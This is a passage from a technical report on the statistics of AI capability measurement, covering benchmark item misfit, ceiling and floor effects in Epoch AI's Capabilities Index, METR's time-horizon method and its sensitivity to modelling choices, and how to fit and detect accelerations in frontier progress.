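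Outfit is also unstable in small samples. For an item that every system has a 90% chance of passing, the standard deviation of outfit is about 2.7/√(number of systems). With 20 systems that is 0.6, so a value of 1.5 could easily occur by chance. With 2,000 systems it is 0.06, so even a harmless misfit of 1.2 is statistically significant. If some systems are related, the effective sample size is smaller than the number of systems.

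In Land and Bikel's audit, 98% of the top 100 items had wrong keys when the audit used all 114 systems, 90% when it used 29 and 71% when it used seven. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 systems from at least ten organisations. Few benchmarks for dangerous capabilities are likely to have results from that many systems.

Testing many items also produces false alarms, about 20 for 398 sound items at the usual 5% threshold. The HarmBench study avoided this by simulating 5,000 tables without group differences, taking the largest value in each, and setting its cut-off so that only 5% of those largest values exceeded it.

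### Profile, extra parameter or deletion

If the misfit corresponds to a recognisable skill, reporting several scores keeps all the evidence. On HarmBench, that would mean one score for each type of request. However, each score is then based on fewer items, and a forecaster has to extrapolate several trends.

An extra parameter can separate out a known disturbance while keeping a single scale. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* examined 1,348 systems on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. Its method places systems and items on a map, where a system does better on the items near it. The 250 navigation questions formed two clusters, one where the right answer was "Yes" and one where it was "No", so the researchers gave each system an extra term for each possible right answer. Leaving this term out of the scores moved two systems hundreds of places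 in opposite directions, although their total scores were only 14 answers apart. The term measures a system's tendency to do better on questions with a particular right answer, but researchers still have to decide whether that tendency belongs in the score.

Deleting an item is right when someone has confirmed that it is faulty, and it can change rankings a great deal. According to Truong and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second on GSM8K after the benchmark was revised. A poor fit statistic alone is a weaker reason to delete an item. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, kept only the half of each benchmark's items that differed least between families of systems. Overall rankings barely changed on any of the five benchmarks. But on four of them, among pairs of systems from different families that had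 scored within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% swapped places, compared with 11% to 25% when they kept a random half of similar difficulty.

Deleting the items and systems that fit poorly also makes the remaining data fit better, whether or not the model is right. Unexpectedly low scores by frontier systems on a benchmark may be the first evidence that one skill is improving more slowly than the others, and removing that benchmark would leave a smoother trend and an overconfident forecast. Researchers can limit this risk by fixing the rule for deletion before they see which systems it favours, and by publishing the results with and without the deletions.

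## What can the scale say about systems that outscore its hardest items?

When a system scores close to 100% on even the hardest items, the scale can show that its ability is above a certain level but not how far above. The formula gives a valid expected score for any ability, but a precise estimate of ability requires items near the system's level.

### Precision along the scale

To get a system's ability from one benchmark, we read its score off the benchmark's curve. Where the curve is flat, a small error in the score becomes a large error in ability:

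error in ability ≈ error in score / (slope × p × (1 − p))

FrontierMath Tier 4 contains the hardest problems in FrontierMath. In a simplified version of the ECI that uses Epoch AI's public code, a score of 50% on Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75 points. A score of 95% implies about 176, give or take 4. These figures correspond to a slope of about 0.2 and a scatter of about 3.8 percentage points. The simplified version assumes the scatter is the same at every score, but real scatter shrinks near 0% and 100%, so the last column below uses the ECI's own noise formula instead.

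| Score | Error in ECI points, constant scatter | Error in ECI points, shrinking scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 95% | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 19 | 3.8 |

The margin is also uneven, although "give or take 4" implies it is symmetric. If the scatter is constant, a score 3.8 percentage points below 95% would lower the system's estimate by 3 ECI points, while a score the same amount above 95% would raise it by 7.

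Neither column accounts for faulty questions, which matter most near the top. Suppose a system scores 92.5% on a four-option test. Adjusted for guessing, its score is 90%, a logit of 2.2. If faulty questions cap the raw score at 94%, the adjusted score is 97.8% and the logit is 3.8. With a cap of 93%, they are 99.3% and 4.9. At a slope of 0.1, lowering the cap from 94% to 93% therefore raises the estimate by 11 ECI points.

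When each item is a single question, the standard error of ability is 1 divided by the square root of the questions' total Fisher information. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with slope 1 and difficulty 0. The standard error is 0.06 for a system with ability 0, but 1.05 for one with ability 7, which should get only about one question wrong. If the difficulties were spread evenly from −5 to 5, the standard errors would be 0.10 and 0.29, so the test would measure the first system less precisely but the second much more precisely.

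Anthropic already faces this problem. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside summary of Anthropic's method, most benchmarks in the company's index lie below the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which makes that system's score less certain.

### Why a perfect score has no best estimate

If a system answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, the probability of that result is the product of its chances of answering each question correctly. This probability keeps rising with ability, so an ability of 10 fits better than 5, and 100 fits better still. Maximum likelihood therefore gives no finite estimate of the system's ability.

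A perfect score still sets a lower limit on a system's ability. If a test has 20 questions, all with difficulty 0 and slope 1, a system with ability 1.8 has an 86% chance of answering each one correctly and about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right. We can therefore be fairly confident that a system with a perfect score has an ability above 1.8. With 1,000 such questions, the limit rises to 5.8.

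To get a single number, the analyst has to add something to the data, such as a prior. With a bell-shaped prior centred on 0, the most probable ability after 20 right answers is 2.1 if the prior's standard deviation is 1 and 3.2 if it is 2. The system's answers are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the analyst assumed beforehand.

A flat prior doesn't help. The ECI's prior is flat from −50 to 50 on the raw scale. If we combined it with 20 right answers out of 20, the posterior for the system's ability would be spread almost evenly between about 3.5 and 50, with a mean near 27. That mean would mostly reflect the choice of 50 as the upper limit.

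The older least-squares method needs a penalty for the same reason. Epoch AI still uses this method to estimate abilities for its domain versions of the ECI, and adds the following to the total squared error for each system:

0.1 / (systems + 2 × benchmarks − 2) × ability²

With 264 systems and 59 benchmarks, the penalty's multiplier is only 0.00026. But for a system with perfect scores on two benchmarks of difficulty 0 and slope 1, only the penalty keeps the ability estimate from growing without limit. The estimate is 3.8, and it would be 4.8 if the penalty were a tenth as strong.

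This could happen in practice, because a system needs results on only two benchmarks in a domain to get a score there. If both results are perfect, every bootstrap resample of them is perfect too, so the error bars would reflect uncertainty about the benchmarks but not the possibility that the system is far more able than those benchmarks can measure.

### The dispute over clipping

In the general ECI, Epoch AI clips perfect scores to 0.999 to keep the estimates finite. If ability is read directly from the curve, a score of 0.999 puts a system 6.9 logits above the benchmark's difficulty, while a score of 0.99 puts it 4.6 logits above. With a slope of 0.1, those distances are 69 and 46 ECI points, and a perfect score gives no reason to choose one clipping value over the other.

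On 17 November 2026, 13 days after Epoch AI published the Bayesian method, Tim H reported that the index is sensitive to this choice.

This happens because the noise follows a beta distribution, under which the weight of a score depends on its odds, score/(1 − score). Changing a score from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the odds from 99 to 999. If the benchmark's noise is 0.1, this multiplies the plausibility of an expected score of 99%, relative to one of 95%, by about nine. For least squares, the same change is only 0.9 percentage points and has little effect.

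Suppose a system scores 50% on four benchmarks of difficulty 150, which puts its ability at 150. It also gets perfect scores on easier benchmarks of difficulty 120, where it should average 95%. All the benchmarks have slope 0.1 and noise 0.1, and we hold these values fixed. The table shows how far the perfect scores raise the ability estimate.

| Method | 100% entered as | One perfect score | Eight perfect scores |
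|---|---|---|---|
| Beta distribution | 0.999 | +1.3 | +5.5 |
| Beta distribution | 0.99 | +0.4 | +2.2 |
| Least squares | 0.999 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Least squares | 0.99 | +0.1 | +0.5 |

The choice of clipping value moves the estimate by less than a point when there is one perfect score, but by 3.3 points when there are eight, which is almost three months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The four scores of 50% limit this effect, which is a good argument for Epoch AI's rule requiring four mid-range scores. In the real index, the clipping value would also change the benchmarks' difficulties, slopes and noise, and the positions of the two anchor systems, so the total effect could be larger or smaller.

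Using the same limit for every benchmark also fails to account for the length of the test. On a test with 40 tasks, the highest score below 100% is 97.5%, which has a logit of 3.7. Solving the last task raises the logit to 6.9, the value for the 99.9% limit. That is a jump of 32 ECI points if we read it off a curve with slope 0.1. One alternative is to count a perfect score as half a mistake, which gives 98.75% for 40 tasks and 99.95% for 1,000. Another is to treat 100% as "at least 99.9%", so that it counts only as evidence that the expected score is high.

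Small changes in testing conditions can also determine whether a system reaches this part of the curve. ARC Prize measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with its standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserves the system's reasoning between requests. On an item with slope 0.1, those two results would imply abilities 64 ECI points apart. Most of that gap comes from the second score being nearly perfect, since a score of 95% would have reduced it to 24 points.

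### New benchmarks that almost no system can solve

The same problem occurs at the bottom of the curve. If every system fails a benchmark, its difficulty could be any large value. Scores slightly above zero are of limited help, because they can't determine both the difficulty and the slope.

Suppose the best system has an ECI of 150 and scores 2% on a new benchmark.

| Assumed slope | Implied difficulty | Time until the frontier scores 50%, at 14 points a year |
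|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 189 | 2.8 years |
| 0.2 | 169 | 1.4 years |
| 0.3 | 163 | 11 months |

A slightly better system, at 155, should score 3.3% if the slope is 0.1 and 8.4% if it is 0.3. On a 50-question test, that is about two correct answers versus four, a difference that chance could easily hide.

Lucky guesses can produce the overestimated difficulties that Ho and colleagues suspect in their fit. If weak and strong systems all score about 2% by guessing, scores hardly rise with ability, so the fitted slope is shallow and the estimated difficulty is very high. A forecaster who relied on that estimate would expect the benchmark to take longer to saturate than it will.

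The error can also go the other way. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 nano had an ECI of 138.81 and scored 8% on FrontierMath, and GPT-5 mini had an ECI of 141.96 and scored 19%. A curve through these two points has a slope of 0.31 and a difficulty of 147. It predicts a score of about 75% at an ECI of 150, but GPT-5, which has that ECI, scored 25%. Replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 gives a slope of 0.12 and a difficulty of 159. The first two systems were only three ECI points apart, so small departures from the curve had a large effect on the slope.

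### Extending the scale upwards

The most direct remedy is to add harder items and link them to the old ones through systems that score in the middle of the range on both. GPT-5 mini was a useful link between two mathematics benchmarks because it scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath. If two benchmarks have slope 0.1 and difficulties 20 points apart, a system halfway between them should score 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. If the difficulties are 80 points apart, the halfway system should score 98% and 2%, which are both on the flat parts of the curves. Linking the two then requires a benchmark of intermediate difficulty.

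This method assumes that the new benchmark measures the same ability as the old one. It also takes time, because the new benchmark's difficulty stays uncertain until several systems of clearly different ability have begun to solve it. Running one system at several levels of reasoning effort could provide intermediate scores sooner, if less effort has the same effect on results as lower ability.

**Finer grading** gets more information out of long tasks that systems rarely finish. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a system that fails a step can't continue. With a 50% chance of passing each step, a system finishes 0.1% of such tasks, and with a 60% chance it finishes 0.6%. On a benchmark of 40 tasks, both would probably score zero. But on average they complete 10% and 15% of the steps, a difference that an evaluator might detect.

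The ten steps shouldn't enter the fit as ten independent items, since a system has to pass the first to attempt the second. Psychometricians' partial credit model treats the task as one item with several possible scores:

ln(chance of completing exactly k steps / chance of completing exactly k − 1) = ability − difficulty of step k

Giving partial credit for completed steps assumes that the early steps test the same ability as the late ones. If the first eight steps are routine and the ninth needs an original idea, partial credit will make the whole task look closer to solved than it is. The difficulty of a step that no system has passed also remains unknown.

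Grading can also be finer at the top. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. Counting actions could separate two systems that both solve every level, provided efficiency reflects the ability the scale is meant to measure.

**Expert or predicted difficulties** can place an item on the scale before any system solves it. Specialists rate how hard the item is, or a statistical model predicts its difficulty from the features that make already calibrated items hard. The time people need for a task can also stand in for its difficulty. All of these methods assume that whatever made past items hard for AI systems will also make new ones hard. Human judgment can be badly misleading here, as with visual puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI systems.

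We can test predictions of an item's difficulty on items whose difficulties are already known. A typical error of one logit would be 10 ECI points at a slope of 0.1, or almost nine months of progress at the frontier. The error may well be larger for the hardest items, because they lie outside the range on which the predictions were tested. It would be sensible to use a predicted difficulty as a wide prior that real scores can later override.

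**Head-to-head comparison** avoids fixed items altogether. Two systems attempt the same task, a judge picks the better result, and the opponent's ability takes the place of the item's difficulty:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability of A − ability of B)))

If each new system beats the previous one 73% of the time, measured ability rises by one unit per generation, even after every system has passed the hardest fixed test. The formula also predicts that a system will beat the one two generations back 88% of the time, which evaluators can check. This prediction would fail if systems beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

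The method assumes that the judge can recognise the better answer, which becomes harder to guarantee when the systems know more than the judge. It can also reach a ceiling, because two systems that both do a task perfectly will each win about half the time, even if one is more capable on other tasks.

Epoch AI leaves such rankings, including WebDev Arena, out of the ECI because the index needs scores between 0 and 1. Adding them would require a rule for converting a lead in wins into ECI points. Analysts could estimate that rule from systems with both kinds of score, but they would have to assume that it still holds for systems that exceed the range of every benchmark.

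## Can the time a person needs stand in for difficulty?

Human completion time is a good guide to how hard software tasks are for AI systems on average, but a poor guide to individual tasks and to some other kinds of work. Its best-known use is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. The growth trend in these horizons has held up well under reanalysis, but a single system's horizon can change by a third or more depending on which reasonable choices analysts make.

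### A difficulty fixed in advance

METR's formula is a close relative of the two-parameter model:

logit = slope × (ln(time horizon) − ln(task length))

In METR's model, the logarithm of the horizon serves as ability and the logarithm of the task length as difficulty. METR gets a task's difficulty by timing people, whereas the ECI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the systems' scores. METR also gives each system its own slope, instead of giving one to each item as the two-parameter model does.

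Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6. On a one-hour task, its logit is 0.6 × ln(12) = 1.5, which is an 82% chance of success. On a 24-hour task, the chance is 40%. The chance is 80% on a task of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which METR reports as the 80% time horizon.

The task lengths come from a suite of 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people timed are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, it uses an expert's estimate instead.

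This approach has three advantages over a scale like the ECI. Hours are a familiar unit, unlike ECI points. METR can also fit each system's curve separately, so a new system's results never change an old system's horizon. And a task has a difficulty value before any system has solved it, so the scale can extend beyond the hardest task solved so far.

That last advantage holds only while METR has long enough tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

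METR (2026) stresses that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can work alone for 12 hours. When a system can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The human times come from people new to the code, so someone who already knows the project would often be quicker.

When each system has its own slope, a system with a longer horizon can do worse on short tasks. Suppose system A has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.5, and system B has a horizon of one hour and a slope of 1. On five-minute tasks, A succeeds 83% of the time and B 92%, and B stays ahead on every task shorter than 30 minutes. The ECI's formula doesn't allow such a reversal.

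### Equal length, unequal difficulty

Tasks of the same length clearly differ in difficulty, but the formula treats them as equally hard. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length were all that mattered, GPT-5 would have had mixed results on nearly every task in that range.

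Nguyen and Fithian (2026) measured the same effect across 26 systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. If the standard formula (with one slope for all systems) were right and repeated attempts were independent, a system's attempts at a given task should have all succeeded or all failed in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less evidence than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

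An independent Bayesian reanalysis from February 2026 let each task's difficulty deviate from what its length predicts. It found that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

This spread barely affects the 50% horizon but makes the 80% horizon much shorter. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, but half the tasks of that length are two logits harder than average and half are two logits easier. Its chances on the two halves are 35% and 97%, so it averages only 66% at that length and reaches 80% only on shorter tasks. If its chance on the average task is 50%, its chances on the two halves are 12% and 88%, which still average 50%.

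For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes on randomly chosen tasks, compared with METR's published 15 minutes. METR's researchers replied that their curve is closer to the second definition, because they fit it to the results on all tasks of each length, easy and hard. A statistician who works with METR had also built a Bayesian version, and its 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's. The two analyses probably disagree because the reanalysis counted errors in the experts' time estimates as real differences in difficulty. Estimates of the 80% horizon are therefore still uncertain, and forecasts that depend on it should have wide margins of error.

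### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve that could rise at different rates but never fall. In their fuller model, each task has a latent difficulty that depends on how long the task takes a human, on its family of similar tasks, and on a residual specific to the task. All systems share one slope, so this is a kind of Rasch model with human time as a predictor of difficulty.

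The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

Suppose each doubling of task length normally adds 0.5 logits of difficulty, but only 0.1 in the flat stretch. Lengthening the horizon from 2 to 30 minutes takes 3.9 doublings, which would require an ability gain of 0.39 logits. Elsewhere, the same gain would lengthen the horizon by a factor of 1.7. Small errors in measured ability likewise produce large errors in the horizon, so horizons in this range are unstable.

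Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on families of tasks left out of the fit, and the curves did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest systems, the curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch has little bearing on estimates of where the frontier is today.

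They also found, unexpectedly, that their model's ability estimates for each system match METR's published log horizons almost perfectly after a single linear rescaling (R-squared 0.996). The new model's own time horizons match METR's less closely. A system's result on METR's chart depends on all 228 tasks, so the flat stretch hardly affects the estimate of its ability and distorts only the conversion into minutes. METR's chart therefore shows ability on these tasks well, but the times on part of its vertical axis are misleading.

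The same thing could happen at the other end, where tasks that take people a week or a month may not continue the straight line. A formula that assumes a straight line can't reveal a departure from it. There is also little human data to check against. By one METR statistician's count, people had completed only about five of the 30 longest tasks.

Outside software, the link between human time and difficulty can be much weaker. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues found human time a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant work. An item response model could still estimate the difficulty of such tasks from the systems' results, but it couldn't express ability in hours.

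### Four curves with one past and different futures

The February reanalysis also compared four models of how ability grows with release date: a straight line (which means exponential growth in the horizon), two curves that accelerate and one that levels off. All four fitted METR's data about equally well, but their forecasts differ strongly. Systems almost never reach a one-month horizon under the curve that levels off, while they eventually reach it under the other three.

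METR's researchers objected that the main analysis left out the oldest systems. METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and the researchers expected most of the alternatives to fit that longer history badly. The analyst added the old data and still couldn't distinguish between the four curves. The longer history bent toward faster growth in recent years, and no single smooth curve fit that bend well.

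METR argues for exponential growth because it fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth did. METR rejects a curve that levels off because growth shows no sign of slowing. That is a fair reason not to predict a plateau, but it doesn't rule one out because, as METR says, the early part of such a curve looks exponential. Choosing between continued exponential growth and a plateau therefore requires evidence other than the fit.

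### METR's review of its own method

In March 2026, METR found that its software had been penalising steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Fixing this lowered the estimated 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. METR (2026) then reviewed its other modelling choices. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to them, because it had the longest horizon and few tasks in the suite were hard enough to constrain its curve.

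| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the fix | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| One slope shared by all systems | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Corrected for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The strangest result is in the second row, where giving the system credit for easy tasks it failed lowers its horizon. Those failures had made the fitted curve shallower, because a steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks and makes even a few failures there very improbable. With few long tasks to hold it down at the other end, the shallower curve crossed 50% at a longer task length. *How to game the METR plot* describes the opposite distortion, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet got a horizon of only 59 minutes despite solving about 60% of the tasks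 that take one to two hours. It had solved none of those between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down.

A shared slope avoids much of this, and it predicted left-out families of tasks better than any other method METR tried. Estimating a slope for each system apparently adds more noise than information. This is similar to the Rasch result from question-level benchmarks, except that there the slopes belong to questions instead of systems.

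The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are from RE-Bench, and all five have public solutions. METR considers the scores legitimate because Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks and Opus 4.6 does well on optimisation problems in general. These five tasks can account for most of a 40% change. METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

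METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Because of these errors, the longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the time horizons of the best systems.

To correct for this, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. If doubling the noise raises the horizon by half, removing it should lower the horizon by a third. For Opus 4.6 the correction was 36%, but METR says anything from 0% to 60% is plausible.

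*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how uncertainty in the human times affects the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

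The trend is sturdier because multiplying every time by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. For example, if every recorded time were twice the true one, horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours would really be 30 minutes, 1 hour and 2 hours. The doubling time can change only if the ratio of recorded to true time varies with task length. This may be the case in METR's data if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, since the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and asked METR for more.

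### The November 2026 update

METR has since added much longer tasks. Its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. Public systems now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months. The 3.6-month figure suggests slightly faster growth, though part of the difference could come from the change of tasks.

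Systems usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. This is a problem for measuring difficulty in human time, because once systems do a task better than the people whose times define its difficulty, there is no longer an obvious threshold for success, and the quality of the result matters more than whether it passes.

The update also includes open-ended tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked systems to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on hard-to-score tasks, but a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks doesn't mean that systems can do every kind of work that takes a person a day.

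### Converting ability into hours

Because both scales are built on logits, ability should be roughly a straight-line function of the log horizon. In 2025, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from their ability estimates to METR's log horizons and got an R-squared of 0.85. That is a strong relationship, but the unexplained 15% of the variance matters when we convert logarithms back into hours. If log horizons have a standard deviation of 2.5 doublings, the typical error is about one doubling, so a horizon estimated at 10 hours could easily be 5 or 20.

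The two recent growth rates give another rough conversion. If the frontier gains 14 ECI points a year while horizons double every 3.6 months, one doubling corresponds to about 4.2 points. Refits and new data raised GPT-6 Astra's ECI by three points between September and November 2026, which at that rate would have increased its estimated horizon by more than 60%.

A forecast from February 2026 had this problem. To predict the horizons of GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 before METR published them, an independent analyst added four newer benchmarks to the ECI's data and refitted the abilities. The analyst then fitted a line relating those abilities to METR's log horizons for eight earlier systems. The line fitted those eight well, but it predicted a much longer horizon for Opus 4.6 than for GPT-5.3 Codex, mostly because of one very high score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2.

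Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with results on many of the same benchmarks. Adding it made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro harder, and moved GPT-5.3 Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither of those two systems had taken a new test. The newest benchmarks had so few scores that their difficulties were barely known, so the time horizons calculated from them were also uncertain. The analyst's personal guess for Opus 4.6, made before the refit, was about 8.7 hours. METR's corrected figure is 12 hours, or a little over 7 on private tasks alone.

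Naam (2026) raises a bigger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compared converted 80% horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and the converted horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the internal ones. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 18 months of progress at METR's current pace.

This comparison doesn't isolate the conversion, because internal research is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. The estimates are also weakest at the 80% level. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations of METR's chart. If that continues, no fixed correction factor will turn a benchmark horizon into a real-world one, and the two will need separate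 forecasts.

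## How fast has ability grown with release date and training compute?

The best AI systems' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, roughly twice as fast as before. Most other measures researchers have checked also show faster growth, but they may all share the same error. We know much less about how much of the growth came from larger training runs, because few companies still publish how much compute they use.

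### Drawing the line

To draw a trend, we choose which systems count as the frontier, plot their ability against release date, and fit a straight line by least squares:

ability = starting level + rate × years since the start

Release dates enter only at this stage, because the ECI's calibration doesn't use them.

In its trend analysis of September 2026, Epoch AI counts a system as frontier if it had the highest ability when it was released. Thirteen reasoning systems qualify, from o1-mini at 136.6 in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 in June 2026. The line through them rises by 14.2 points a year. The line through ten non-reasoning systems, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by 6.4 points a year. In its FAQ, Epoch AI treats only changes in the rate as informative, because the unit is arbitrary.

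Using only the last eight of the thirteen systems, starting with GPT-5 in August 2025, gives a rate of 16.7 points a year instead of 14.2. The standard error of that rate is about 1.3 points, so this is only weak evidence of a further acceleration.

The choice of systems can affect the growth rate more. GPT-5 scored 150.0, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 eight and a half months later, which is 12 points a year. But the list of record systems includes GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation on each answer and scored 161.7. The rate from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro is 16.5 points a year, partly because it compares an ordinary version with a premium one.

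It can also be unclear which system holds the record. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The leading system can depend on the domain. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports that Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index but 164 on the software version, below the 167 that Claude Fable 5.1 had scored.

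### One line or two?

Ho and colleagues first fitted a single line to the frontier systems in their 2025 data. Ability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Their ten best systems, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other, a little over four months of progress at that rate.

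Extending the line gives an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which converts to an ECI of 192. A test of how such a forecast can fail repeated the exercise as if it were the start of September 2024, and the line slightly underestimated what systems achieved over the next year. That date was deliberately chosen as the least favourable, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning systems.

A forecaster with a shorter history would have done much worse. In the September 2026 scores, five systems set records between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and the line through them rises by only 2.3 points a year. Extended to August 2025, it reaches 131, but GPT-5 scored 150. The line depends heavily on GPT-4's score of 126.2, which has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. Moving GPT-4 to the bottom of that interval triples the rate to 6.9 points a year and raises the forecast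 to 137, which is still 13 points too low.

When one line fits badly, we can allow a break:

ability = starting level + rate × years + change in rate × years since the break

The last term is zero before the break. The software tries many break dates and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This was an increase of about 1.95 times, just below the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration. The single rate of 0.55 therefore combines a slower period and a faster one.

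In an earlier analysis of the ECI, Epoch AI extended the data back to December 2021 and also found a break in April 2024. It warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

| Analysis | Earlier rate, ECI points a year | Later rate | Where the rate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (converted) | 8.4 | 16.4 | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data from December 2021 | about 8 | about 15 | April 2024 |
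| Epoch AI, data from 2023 | 6 | 14 | Between non-reasoning and reasoning systems |

April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning systems, which seems too early if they caused the change. The form of the fit may explain this. In the first two analyses, the lines before and after the break have to meet, so the fit can't include a sudden jump. If there was one, the faster line has to start early to reach the scores that followed it. The third analysis uses two independent lines. On 12 September 2024, when o1-mini appeared, the line for reasoning systems was 4.7 points above the other, equal to almost nine months of progress at the older rate. Extended backwards, the lines cross in early February 2024.

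### How soon could we notice an acceleration?

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which benchmarks became harder at a steady rate while the systems' ability suddenly began to grow faster. They estimated the abilities from the scores alone, fitted a line with a break, and reported an acceleration if the ratio of the two slopes passed a threshold.

With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. Noise affected the delay most. Detection took 4.1 times as long on average when noise rose from half the baseline to four times the baseline. Detection was 27% faster when the acceleration applied to all systems than when it applied to only a quarter of them. Whether the pace doubled, quadrupled or rose eightfold made little difference to the delay.

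When the true pace was constant, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose there is a 10% chance that progress has recently sped up, and the method would detect a real acceleration 90% of the time. If the method reports an acceleration, the probability that it is real is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.9 × 0.38), or only 21%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating such a report as a reason to investigate.

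Two things make false alarms likely. The software fits the break date to the data, so it tends to find a date where chance has changed the apparent slope. It also has few systems from which to estimate the new slope. If two frontier systems come out three months apart, and each score has an independent error of 1.5 ECI points, the difference between their scores has an error of 2.1 points. That is an error of 8.5 points a year in the rate, more than the difference between the old pace and the new one.

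### Four measures and eight curves

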